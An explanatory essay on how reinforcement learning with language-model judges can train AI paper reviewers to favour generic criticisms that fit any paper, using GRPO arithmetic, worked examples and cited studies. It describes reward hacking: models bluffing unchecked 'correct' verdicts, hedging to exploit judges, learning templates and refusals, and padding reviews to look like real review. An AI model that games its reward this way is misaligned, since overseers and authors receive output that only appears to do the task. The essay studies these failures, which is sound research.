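# Why reinforcement learning can teach AI reviewers to make criticisms that fit any paper

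## How an AI reviewer is trained and rewarded

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a scientific paper and writes criticisms of it, as a referee does for a journal or conference. According to a survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, language models became able to take in a whole manuscript and return a credible review around 2023. Researchers have since begun to train models specifically for reviewing, and several groups use reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes reviews, a judge scores them, and training makes reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model, and its score is the reward. Training therefore moves the model towards whatever the judge accepts, which can include criticisms that the judge would accept for almost any paper.

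### Two criticisms of one paper

Take an invented paper. Its authors have found a way to shrink a machine translation system by deleting parts of it, and they test the smaller system on eight languages. In Section 6 they conclude that it translates as well as the original in all eight. Yet in Table 3 the smaller system has a score of 27 on Finnish and the original has 31. Two referees send in one criticism each:

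- "The authors should add more ablations and baselines."
- "Table 3 contradicts the conclusion in Section 6: on Finnish the smaller system scores four points below the original."

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what it contributed, and a baseline is a rival method that the authors run for comparison. We call the two criticisms the "baseline request" and the "table criticism" from here on.

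Each of them is a review point, meaning one self-contained criticism or question in a review. The baseline request is an always-applicable criticism because a judge would accept it for nearly any paper in the field, since no paper contains every experiment its authors could have run. The table criticism is paper-specific. Its truth depends on the contents of Table 3 and Section 6, so it would make no sense in a review of any other paper. It is also riskier for the referee, since anyone can look up the Finnish row and see whether the referee misread it.

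*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests for the quality of a review point. A point is sound if its premises are correct, according to the paper under review or to knowledge in the field. It is substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim of the paper, or the central evidence for that claim, may not hold. A language model labelled 23,215 review points on 989 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It labelled 27.1% of the points both sound and substantive, and 27.9% sound but not substantive. The remaining 45.0% rested on a premise that the model labelled false or could not settle.

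The table criticism passes both tests, but the baseline request is harder to classify. Under the instructions that Ryu and colleagues gave the labelling model, a complaint that the paper lacks an experiment can count as sound if the paper really does lack it. A request that only asks for "more" baselines might still be labelled uncertain, because the instructions put underspecified premises in that class. A request that names one missing baseline is much more likely to pass.

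An always-applicable criticism can still be sound and help improve some papers. Suppose the translation paper compared its smaller system only with the original. Readers then couldn't tell whether choosing carefully what to delete works better than deleting parts at random, so asking for a baseline might be the most useful thing a referee could do. The same request is padding in a review of a paper that already has a dozen baselines. Ryu and colleagues allow for this by instructing the labelling model that a request for more experiments can bear closely on a main claim when the claim needs those experiments. Criticisms also vary in how widely they apply. For example, "Compare against random deletion at the same size" would suit most papers on shrinking models but hardly any outside that area.

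### Imitation first

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning. Engineers show a general language model many papers with existing reviews, and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next word of those reviews. Wu and colleagues say this stage mainly teaches conventions of style and structure, leaving reinforcement learning to improve the content.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, found that without fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning collapsed and the model's overall ratings clustered around 6, whatever the paper. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped fine-tuning for one model. But that model worked on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, whereas a review has no answer key to check it against.

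Research groups differ in which reviews they train a model to imitate. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, started from 16,800 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2020 and trained on those that scored above the 90th percentile on the reward they had designed. Ryu and colleagues kept only points labeled both sound and substantive, and GPT-5.2 had written 72.8% of those. They had asked it to ground its critiques in the paper and avoid checklist comments. But their example of a good critique was a complaint that the paper omits comparisons with strong baselines, which would fit many empirical papers with little change.

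Reinforcement learning makes a model more or less likely to write things it already writes at least some of the time, and a model that has imitated referees will already write requests for baselines.

### Reinforcement with GRPO

Most of the groups that train reviewers this way use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that came out of work on mathematical reasoning, though Zeng and colleagues use Reinforce++. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over all the reviews it could write. A round of GRPO for one paper works as follows.

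1. The policy writes a group of reviews of the same paper. Because it picks its words partly at random, the reviews differ. Taechoyotin and Acuna sample four reviews per paper, Ryu and colleagues six, and *ActReview* (2026), a system that aims at advice authors can act on, uses eight.
2. The judge gives each review a reward, so that a group of n reviews has rewards r₁ to rₙ.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the review did against the others in its group:

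   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

"Std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make reviews with a positive advantage more probable and reviews with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change any review's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

Suppose the policy writes four reviews of the translation paper and they earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If a more generous judge had added 0.3 to every reward, the advantages would be the same, because each reward is compared only with the others in its group. If all four reviews had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this paper. Xie, Chen and colleagues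 (2025), who study critics of computer code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a benefit because training then concentrates on problems where the quality of the critique makes a difference.

The division also exaggerates small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce the same advantages as the more spread-out set, so a difference that may only be noise in the judge affects the policy as much as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts whose outputs vary little in reward. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Ryu and colleagues keep it but use the standard deviation of the whole batch, thirty reviews of five papers, so small differences in reward between reviews of one paper produce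 only small differences in advantage.

The reward usually applies to the complete review rather than to each comment in it. If the review that earned 0.6 contained both the baseline request and the table criticism, the update makes both more probable, even if only one of them raised the score. The policy can learn to separate the two only over many samples, as some reviews include one without the other.

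The remaining ingredient is a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and GRPO subtracts it, times a coefficient β, from the quantity it maximizes. For a single review, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the estimate

p_ref / p − log(p_ref / p) − 1

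where p is the probability of the review under the current policy and p_ref its probability under the reference policy. The estimate is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. According to Xie and colleagues, the term limits over-optimization, in which a policy keeps raising its score after the score has stopped tracking quality.

The divergence penalty restrains the policy only loosely, though small deductions can add up over many updates. By that formula, a review that training has made ten times as probable has a divergence of about 1.4. With the coefficient of 0.003 that Ryu and colleagues chose, the deduction is about 0.004, while advantages commonly reach 1 in either direction. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy was not held close to one fixed model throughout training. *Implicit Hierarchical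 GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, leaves the penalty out. Where the penalty does restrain the policy, it only preserves resemblance to the fine-tuned model. If most of that model's reviews already include requests for baselines, the policy can keep producing them with almost no deduction.

### What the reward can measure

Critics of computer code have an advantage over reviewers of papers. Xie and colleagues pay their critic when a second model, after reading the critique, produces a program that passes its tests. "Handle more edge cases" earns nothing unless the revised program works. Nobody can rerun a paper in that way during training, so the designers of AI reviewers reward things that they hope go along with a good review:

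- Agreement with human ratings: the model puts an overall score on the paper, and the reward rises as that score nears the average that human referees gave.
- A judge's preference between whole reviews: the judge compares the model's review with a reference review, and the model earns 1 if its own wins and 0 if it loses.
- Counts of desired aspects: a classifier labels each sentence as, for instance, a criticism, an example or a suggestion, and the reward grows with the share of sentences that carry such labels.
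- The validity of each point: the judge checks the review points one by one, and the reward is the share it accepts, which is the review's precision.
- Coverage of known criticisms: the reward is the share of good criticisms on a reference list for the paper that the review also raises (its recall).

Many systems combine these rewards. Zeng and colleagues use a weighted sum of rating agreement and judge preference, after finding that the rating reward alone led to overly generic reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) starts with rule-based rewards, including rating agreement, and adds a judge of content in a later phase.

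Ryu and colleagues combine validity and coverage through the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a review of the translation paper makes four points, the judge accepts three as sound and substantive, and the review covers two of the six criticisms on the reference list. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.33, and F1 is 0.46. Because the mean is harmonic, a review that covers nothing on the list scores zero even if the judge accepts every point.

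The researchers also tried rewarding each point separately. An unsound point received a reward of −1, and a sound point without substance received −0.25. A sound and substantive point that was not on the reference list received 0.1, while a point that matched a listed criticism not yet covered received 1.

Rating agreement does not depend on whether a criticism belongs to the paper under review, because it is calculated from the review's numerical rating and ignores the text. Aspect counts hardly depend on this either, since a sentence asking for more baselines counts as a suggestion in any review. Taechoyotin and Acuna add a relevance check that uses METEOR, a machine translation metric, to measure word overlap between the review and the manuscript. When they fitted the reward weights to human preferences, METEOR received 8.67 out of a total of 9. However, METEOR ties the review to the paper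 only through vocabulary, so "add more baselines for the smaller Finnish translation system" would score higher than "add more baselines" while asking for nothing more. *REM-CTX* (2026) goes a little further and rewards reviews that correspond to the manuscript's figures and to outside scholarly material.

When the reward comes from a judge's preference between whole reviews, it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Zeng and colleagues list factual accuracy, completeness, level of detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity as criteria, and a fluent generic review might partly satisfy any of them. Ryu and colleagues built a preference reward to compare with their own reward, and told the judge to penalize generic criticism. Even so, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole review, so one stock request among several good points may not change it.

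To assess validity, the judge uses the paper's text to check whether a criticism is true of that paper, so the table criticism fails if the Finnish scores turn out to be equal. But the judge doesn't check whether the criticism would be equally true of other papers, so a well-worded baseline request can pass just as the table criticism can.

Coverage comes closest to preventing criticisms that fit any paper, because it rewards matches with a reference list of criticisms of this particular paper. The list has about six entries on average in the data of Ryu and colleagues. A criticism matches only if it makes essentially the same point as one on the list and is at least as specific. If the list includes the Finnish discrepancy, the reviewer is rewarded for the table criticism but not for the baseline request. However, if an entry is itself a broad complaint about missing baselines, an equally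 broad request will match it, because the matcher compares the request with that entry and never with other papers.

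## The argument from expected reward

A judge that sees only one paper can't notice that a criticism would suit a thousand others. If such a judge sets the reward, there is a short argument that training will favour the baseline request over the table criticism:

1. The judge mainly checks whether a review point contains an error.
2. A request for more experiments asserts little that could be false.
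3. A paper-specific claim asserts something definite, so it is sometimes wrong.
4. Training makes more probable whatever earns more reward on average.

If all four conditions hold, requests earn more reward on average than specific claims, and training shifts the policy towards requests. The argument depends only on average rewards, so it applies even where a request is fair and useful.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but pieces of it have appeared since 2024. *MARG* (2024), a system in which several language models review a paper together, includes a prompt whose example of a bad comment is that the authors could add more details about their method. Its designers consider this bad because more detail is always possible, so the comment doesn't show whether the paper has a real problem. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) has a nearly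 identical passage about baselines. It recommends saying instead that the paper's baselines are insufficient and that the authors should consider key ones, "such as XYZ". A reviewer could also make that comment about almost any paper by filling in XYZ. Both passages are instructions for writing reviews and don't deal with training.

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a claim close to premises 2 and 3. Specialists in language processing marked the flawed sentences in reviews by people and by three language models. Inexpert statements made up 18.2% of the flawed sentences by people and 6.7% of those by models. Du and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the models' reviews were usually superficial and not specific to the paper, and so avoided expert-level mistakes. But the share of sentences that were flawed was more than twice as high for models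 as for people. Inexpert statements therefore made up about 0.9% of all sentences by models and 1.1% of all sentences by people, so vagueness gave the models little protection overall.

### Why specific claims fail more often

The soundness judge that Ryu and colleagues use shows why specific claims are riskier. It identifies the facts that must be true for a review point to hold, then rejects the point if any of them is clearly false, however good the rest is. Each additional fact a point depends on therefore adds another possible reason for rejection.

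The table criticism depends on at least three facts: that the Finnish scores are 27 and 31, that they belong to the two systems in question, and that the conclusion covers Finnish. If the policy has an independent 85% chance of getting each fact right, it gets all three right only about 61% of the time. The baseline request depends only on the paper lacking some comparison, as every paper does.

Some evidence for this comes from the reviewer that Ryu and colleagues trained. Its comments about inconsistent notation or equations were sound 25.1 percentage points less often than its other comments. One was a correction to a definition in a paper on reinforcement learning, but the corrected definition was identical to the original. Comments containing the words "can you" were sound 15.5 percentage points more often than the rest. One was a request for quantitative evidence of a mechanism that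 a paper on backdoor attacks relied on, with no claim that the mechanism was false.

That question was about one particular paper, so a reviewer can lower the risk by asking instead of asserting, without making the criticism generic. These are also only correlations, since points with and without a phrase may differ in other ways.

Requests also carry some risk, because asking for an experiment implies that the paper lacks it. But authors often agree to them. *AblationBench* (2025) reports that authors accepted the ablations reviewers suggested in 41 of 50 papers, though Du and colleagues point out that authors sometimes compromise even when a review is deficient.

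### A worked example

Suppose the judge accepts the baseline request with probability p_g = 0.95 (g for generic) and the table criticism with probability p_s = 0.60 (s for specific). These probabilities are invented. An accepted point earns 1 and a rejected point earns 0, so the request earns 0.95 on average and the table criticism earns 0.60.

A designer could give a larger reward for specific criticisms. Let v be the reward for an accepted specific criticism, while an accepted request still earns 1. The table criticism then earns 0.60v on average, which is more than the request's 0.95 only if v is above 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. If v is 1.5, for example, the table criticism earns 0.90 on average, which is still less than the request earns.

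The same thing happens when the reward is precision. A review with three specific criticisms has an expected precision of 0.60. If the policy adds one baseline request, expected precision rises to (3 × 0.60 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.69. Replacing the three specific criticisms with similar requests would raise it to 0.95. Adding a point raises expected precision whenever its chance of acceptance is above the average for the rest of the review.

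Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a comparison of this form on tasks other than reviewing. In one, a model had to say whether a computer program was correct. The answer "correct" was never checked, so it earned a reward b even when it was a bluff about a buggy program. The answer "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed, which it managed with probability p.

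The simplest prediction is that the model will keep looking for failing inputs if pr/b is above 1 and will settle on the bluff if it is below 1. This is the condition in the invented example, with r as v, p as p_s and b as p_g. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven combinations of task and starting model. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, but in six of the seven combinations, runs with pr/b far enough below 1 did.

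This supports premise 4 more than the other three. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and, unlike in reviewing, a program or a reference answer could check the risky answers. The threshold also assumes a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The bluff in those experiments was always false, while a request for baselines may be reasonable.

### Punishing errors

Punishing errors sounds like a good way to improve a careless reviewer, but in this situation it strengthens the pull towards requests. Suppose each rejected point costs c. The request now earns p_g − c(1 − p_g) on average, and the specific criticism earns p_s v − c(1 − p_s). The specific criticism earns more if

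p_s v − c(1 − p_s) > p_g − c(1 − p_g)

which rearranges to

v > (p_g + c(p_g − p_s)) / p_s

With c = 0, this gives the earlier factor of 1.58. With c = 1, v has to be above (0.95 + 0.35) / 0.60, or about 2.17, and with c = 3 it has to be above 3.33. The threshold rises because the judge rejects the table criticism 40% of the time and the request only 5% of the time, so each unit added to c lowers the average reward by 0.40 for the table criticism and 0.05 for the request.

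If the policy can also omit a point for zero reward, a high enough penalty removes specific criticism altogether. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, a point loses reward on average once the penalty c exceeds p / (1 − p), where p is the point's chance of acceptance. Bottman and Oblomkov derive the same threshold for when a model should answer "I don't know", and trace it to a 1970 rule by C. Chow about when a classifier should decline to answer. The threshold is 1.5 for the table criticism and 19 for the baseline request, so at any penalty between them, the review with the highest expected reward makes requests and no specific claims.

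Models become more cautious under such penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained without a penalty answered one hard logic puzzle wrongly in 48.4% of attempts and never declined to answer. With a penalty for wrong answers, errors fell to 7.8% and the model declined 70.3% of the time. At a penalty of 5, it declined every time. This caution is harder to notice in a reviewer than in a model that declines to solve a puzzle, because a reviewer that falls back on asking for baselines still appears to be reviewing.

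*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports related behaviour in models that handle both images and text. When the payoffs were uneven, models learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous inputs. They also learned templates that earned high reward whatever the input.

Designers can instead penalise the safe behaviour directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this in image captioning, where a model can exploit the judge by hedging most of its claims. Longer captions are allowed more uncertain phrases, and each phrase over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%. Five extra phrases reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The deduction applies whether or not the hedged claims are true. A penalty for criticisms that transfer to other papers would likewise apply to true and false criticisms.

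### A criticism that needs no reading

Asking for more baselines is also much less work, because the policy can do it without reading the paper. To make the table criticism, it has to find the two Finnish scores and connect them with a sentence elsewhere in the paper. The policy's ability therefore has little effect on the request's chance of acceptance, but a large effect on the table criticism's chance. The table keeps p_g at 0.95 and shows how large v must be for policies of different ability.

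| Chance that the judge accepts the specific criticism (p_s) | v needed with no penalty | v needed with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.75 | 8.50 |
| 0.40 | 2.38 | 3.75 |
| 0.60 | 1.58 | 2.17 |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

A weak policy also produces few correct specific criticisms for training to reinforce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in twenty of its reviews contains a correct specific criticism and one in two contains a request for baselines. If the policy writes six reviews of each paper, about 26% of papers get at least one review with a correct specific criticism, and 98% get at least one with a request for baselines. For the other 74% of papers, a bonus of any size for correct specific criticisms has no effect, because none of the six reviews contains one.

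*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that phrases that would fit almost any machine learning paper were far more common in Llama's reviews than in GPT's. That would be consistent with this account if Llama was worse than GPT at understanding papers.

### When the argument fails

The argument fails if p_g is low enough, or if v or p_s is high enough. The judge's instructions largely determine p_g and v, while p_s depends on how good the policy has become.

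Requesting an experiment is no longer safe if the judge checks whether the paper already contains it. Suppose 40% of the policy's requests are for something already in the paper and the judge catches all of them. Then p_g falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and the table criticism needs a v of only 0.95 to win, or 0.90 with a penalty of 1. The penalty now helps the specific criticism because the request fails more often.

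*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a check in which a language model compares a referee's criticism with the full manuscript. The model can mark a criticism as refuted only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the manuscript, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. To mark a criticism as valid, the model must list at least three terms it searched for.

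As a training reward, though, this check would have a serious gap. It can confirm that something is missing from a paper, but it has no label for confirming an error in the paper. A reviewer could therefore earn credit for correctly requesting a baseline but not for correctly criticizing a wrong entry in a table.

Vague requests are also harder to refute than precise ones. Even if a paper has twelve baselines, a request for "more" still asks for something it lacks. The judge has to withhold credit from such requests because they are underspecified, which Ryu and colleagues' instructions allow.

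**The judge weighs importance.** Ryu and colleagues rate the severity of each review point from 0 to 3, assuming the point is correct. A gap in the evidence that the authors could probably fix by adding support scores 1, and a point needs at least 2 to count as substantive. Of the points that the labelling model rated as sound, 94.6% were linked closely enough to a main claim, but only 49.2% were severe enough.

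The baseline request would probably score 1 if the paper already has many baselines. The table criticism contradicts a main conclusion, so it should score higher. But the policy could learn to add that the main claim is unsupported without the requested experiment, and the judge would then have to work out whether that is true.

A judge that is only better at finding errors wouldn't solve this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply. Stronger judges reduced how much the models exploited judging mistakes. But where the rubric left out important failings, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained models improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check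 whether something is present, while their factual correctness and relevance declined. If a rubric for reviews doesn't mention importance, the baseline request can pass even the strictest check for errors.

**The reward includes coverage.** Rewarding coverage raises v for the specific criticisms on the reference list. We can calculate the increase from the rewards for single points that Ryu and colleagues tried, if we keep the invented acceptance rates and treat them as the chances that each point is sound.

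If the table criticism is on the list, it earns 1 when sound and −1 when unsound, for an average of 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20. If it isn't, it earns only 0.1 when sound, and the average is 0.60 × 0.1 − 0.40 × 1 = −0.34. The baseline request, when it is off the list but the judge considers it substantive, averages 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.045. The policy has no access to the list, so which criticism has the higher expected reward depends on the chance of a match. The table criticism needs about a 71% chance of being on the list to equal the 0.045 that the baseline request averages off the list.

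If the judge instead considers the request insubstantial, the request loses 0.25 even when it is sound. Its average reward is then about −0.29, and the table criticism needs a chance of only 10%. Coverage therefore works much better when the judge also weighs importance. Its drawback is that a correct criticism missing from the list earns almost nothing, and Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that no list can contain every valid concern.

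Removing coverage from the reward for whole reviews raised precision from 47.4% to 65.0% but lowered recall from 51.4% to 10.3%. The model made criticisms that the judge accepted but that mostly missed the known problems. Those criticisms were not necessarily generic, because a criticism can be specific to the paper without matching a known problem.

*ActReview* ties its reward to the paper under review differently, with a separate rubric for each combination of paper and weakness. Its stated reason is that a generic rubric cannot specify which experiment or evidence matters for a particular paper.

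**The policy becomes accurate enough.** Suppose the judge accepts the table criticism with probability 0.90 instead of 0.60. For that criticism to have the higher expected reward, v must be above 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06, without a penalty, and above (0.95 + 0.05) / 0.90, or 1.11, with a penalty of 1. The request still has the higher expected reward if the judge rewards both equally, but a 12% higher reward for specific criticisms is now enough to reverse this, even with the penalty.

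The policy has to keep making specific criticisms to get better at them, but until it improves, they earn less reward than requests. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. In one of their settings, a logic task, 77% of the model's risky answers were valid before training. When pr/b started at 0.95, all four runs at first moved towards bluffing, but the remaining attempts improved until 86 to 87% were valid, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. When pr/b started at 0.80, every run collapsed. The invented example, with equal rewards for both criticisms, starts at 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63.

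One way to give the policy more time is to reward the risky answer generously at first and cut the reward later. On a harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with a reward only for valid proofs and refutations, then switched to a reward under which pr/b would have been 0.92 for the original model. The model trained this way remained at least 67% honest in all three runs, whereas the original model fell to between 4% and 15% under the second reward before partly recovering. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be a high v early in training.

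This depends on a judge that can distinguish correct specific criticisms from incorrect ones. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded risky answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The answers didn't become more accurate, and all nine of these runs that started below the threshold collapsed. Ryu and colleagues tried a small model as a judge of soundness, but its verdicts had almost no correlation with GPT-5.4's (−0.06). The reviewer they trained with it had a precision of 20.4%, slightly lower than the 23.0% before reinforcement learning. Precision reached 47.4% with a judge trained to imitate GPT-5.4, even though that judge's correlation with GPT-5.4 was still only 0.41.

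## Why GRPO can concentrate a reviewer on a few criticisms

Comparing expected rewards shows which criticism gets a higher reward on average, but GRPO compares a few reviews of one paper at a time, without calculating those averages. The way it compares reviews can narrow a policy to even fewer criticisms.

Suppose the policy writes eight reviews of the translation paper, each with one criticism. Four ask for more baselines, and the judge accepts all four. The other four make specific claims about the paper's tables, and the judge accepts two. If an accepted review earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted review then has an advantage of +0.577, and each rejected review has an advantage of −1.732.

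The advantages of the four requests add up to +2.31. Those of the four specific claims add up to 2 × 0.577 − 2 × 1.732 = −2.31, even though two of the claims were correct. The update still makes the two correct claims more probable. If the policy can detect what distinguishes them from the two wrong ones, it learns to make better claims. Otherwise, features that all four claims share, such as quoting a number from a table, become less probable overall.

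The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of accepted claims, with all four requests still accepted.

| Specific claims accepted, out of four | Advantage of an accepted review | Advantage of a rejected review | Total for the four specific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −3.10 |
| 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −2.31 |
| 3 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −1.51 |
| 4 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

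The penalty for each error grows as the policy improves. With three claims out of four correct, the single rejection outweighs the three acceptances by more than two to one. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, going from two correct claims to three would halve the total loss, but with it the loss shrinks by only about a third.

GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal, as in the last row or in a group of eight baseline requests. It therefore treats a policy that found four correct problems in the paper the same as one that asked for baselines eight times, and the reward does not push the second policy back towards variety. Exact ties are common when the judge only accepts or rejects, but rarer with a graded reward such as F1.

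### Why the commonest accepted criticism gains fastest

In the group of eight, requests become more likely because the judge accepts them more often. But a common criticism can also become more likely relative to a rare one that the judge accepts just as often.

To see why, suppose the policy picks one criticism from a fixed list. Criticism i has a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

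pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

It follows that log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ, so the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. When the policy samples criticism i, a gradient step of size η raises zᵢ by ηAᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other score zₖ by ηAᵢpₖ. The policy samples criticism i with probability pᵢ. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, and given that advantages average zero, the expected change in zᵢ is ηpᵢAᵢ. The expected change in the log-ratio is therefore

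η(pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ)

If both criticisms have the same positive advantage A, this becomes ηA(pᵢ − pⱼ), which is positive whenever criticism i is already more probable. Its lead then grows, which makes the next expected change larger.

Suppose 40% of the policy's reviews make the baseline request and 10% make the table criticism. The judge always accepts both, for a reward of 1, and rejects everything else, for a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so both criticisms have an advantage of 0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. The request's score rises in proportion to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the table criticism's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A reward slightly above 1 would be enough to give the table criticism the higher expected reward, but its score would rise faster than the request's only if its reward were more than about 2.15.

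*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives this result for GRPO. It also shows that if every correct answer earns 1, a policy that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over all of them, so the objective favours neither. Which policy emerges depends on the details of training.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same equation by treating training as a continuous process with no sampling noise. It concludes that maximizing expected reward inevitably leads to mode collapse, where a policy concentrates on a few of its equally good outputs.

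That conclusion is too strong in two respects. First, if every possible output earns the same, all advantages are zero and their equation predicts no change. A common output increases its lead only while some other output earns less, or through chance in sampling. Second, the factor pᵢ comes from using ordinary gradient ascent on the scores. The corresponding expression for the natural gradient, another method, lacks this factor, as Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in passing in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.

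Sinha and colleagues also trained a policy to move through a grid with two end points that earned equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to one end point and seven to the other. The policy found both early in training, but under GRPO almost all of its attempts eventually ended at the one with more paths. Similarly, many paths lead to a baseline request, because it can follow almost any opening sentence and be worded in many ways. Fewer paths lead to the table criticism, because it has to contain the right two numbers.

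### A policy with three correct answers

Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism on a policy small enough to observe completely. The policy chose among 20 outputs, of which three were correct and earned a reward of 1, while the other 17 earned 0. They trained it for 300 steps from each of three starting points, where the probabilities of the correct outputs were in the ratios 4:2:1, 1.5:1.2:1 and 1:1:1. They ran each starting point five times with different random seeds.

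They describe the collapse in four stages, where K is the number of outputs that the policy samples at each step:

1. **Sampling.** An output with probability p appears Kp times on average, so the policy samples common outputs more often.
2. **Amplification.** All correct samples have the same advantage, so an output that appears more often receives a larger total update.
3. **Divergence.** The larger update widens the gap in probability, which makes the next sample more unequal.
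4. **Pruning.** An output with a probability far below 1/K hardly ever appears. Without appearing it can't gain, and it loses probability as others rise. With K = 8, an output with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups.

When one correct output started out more probable than the others, it came to dominate in all five runs, even when the starting ratio was only 1.5:1.2:1. From that start, the entropy of the distribution over correct outputs, which measures how evenly probability is spread, ended at about 32% of its maximum, equivalent to about 1.4 equally likely outputs out of three. From 4:2:1, it ended at about 16%, equivalent to about 1.2. When all three started equally probable, one output also came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance, with one output dominating in three runs and the other two in one run each.

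The total probability of correct outputs stayed high throughout, so a graph of the reward would have shown no problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) likewise argues that a metric that scores a language model's outputs one at a time can't reveal mode collapse, because each output scores well. A judge that scores reviews one at a time has the same limitation.

### Losing wrong answers is not collapse

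A policy becomes less varied as it learns to replace wrong answers with right ones, so Yu and colleagues define collapse using only valid correct solutions. They group these solutions by strategy, calculate the entropy H of the distribution over strategies, and take exp(H) as the effective number of strategies. Collapse occurs when training substantially reduces this number.

The definition applies to a reviewer if we replace strategies with distinct criticisms. In this invented example, the policy can make the baseline request, any of four correct specific criticisms, or various wrong ones.

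| | Baseline request | Each of the four correct specific criticisms | All wrong criticisms | Effective number of correct criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 40% | 3.0 |
| After training that removes only errors | 66.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 3.0 |
| After training that favours the request | 96% | 1% | 0% | 1.25 |

Both trained policies earn full reward from a judge that only checks for errors. The first requests baselines more often only because it stopped making mistakes, which isn't mode collapse. The second has lost more than half of its effective variety. A rise in baseline requests therefore doesn't by itself show that training caused mode collapse.

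Yu and colleagues trained two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using six training objectives, including GRPO. Every trained model for which they could report the range of correct strategies had lost some of that range, though they trained each one only once. Overall entropy was a poor guide to performance. The GTPO objective drove it almost to zero early in training, yet the two models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard test.

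### Variety within one paper and across papers

These experiments measure variety among outputs for one prompt, which for a reviewer means variety among reviews of one paper. The argument about always-applicable criticisms concerns repetition of the same criticism across reviews of many papers. A reviewer can write similar reviews of one paper without repeating the same criticisms across papers, and vice versa.

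Suppose one reviewer picks at random from the same eight stock criticisms for every paper. A second reviewer, given eight papers, makes a different criticism of each, and repeats that criticism whenever it reviews the same paper again. The first reviewer's criticisms vary more within each paper, but only the second's depend on what the paper contains.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate the two properties with an identity from information theory. If X is the input and Z the text that the model produces, then

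H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the text, H(Z | X) is the variety that remains for a given input, and the mutual information, I(X; Z), is how much you can learn about the input from the text. If each paper is equally likely, both reviewers have a total variety of 3 bits. H(Z | X) is 3 bits for the stock reviewer and zero for the other, while I(X; Z) is zero for the stock reviewer and 3 bits for the other.

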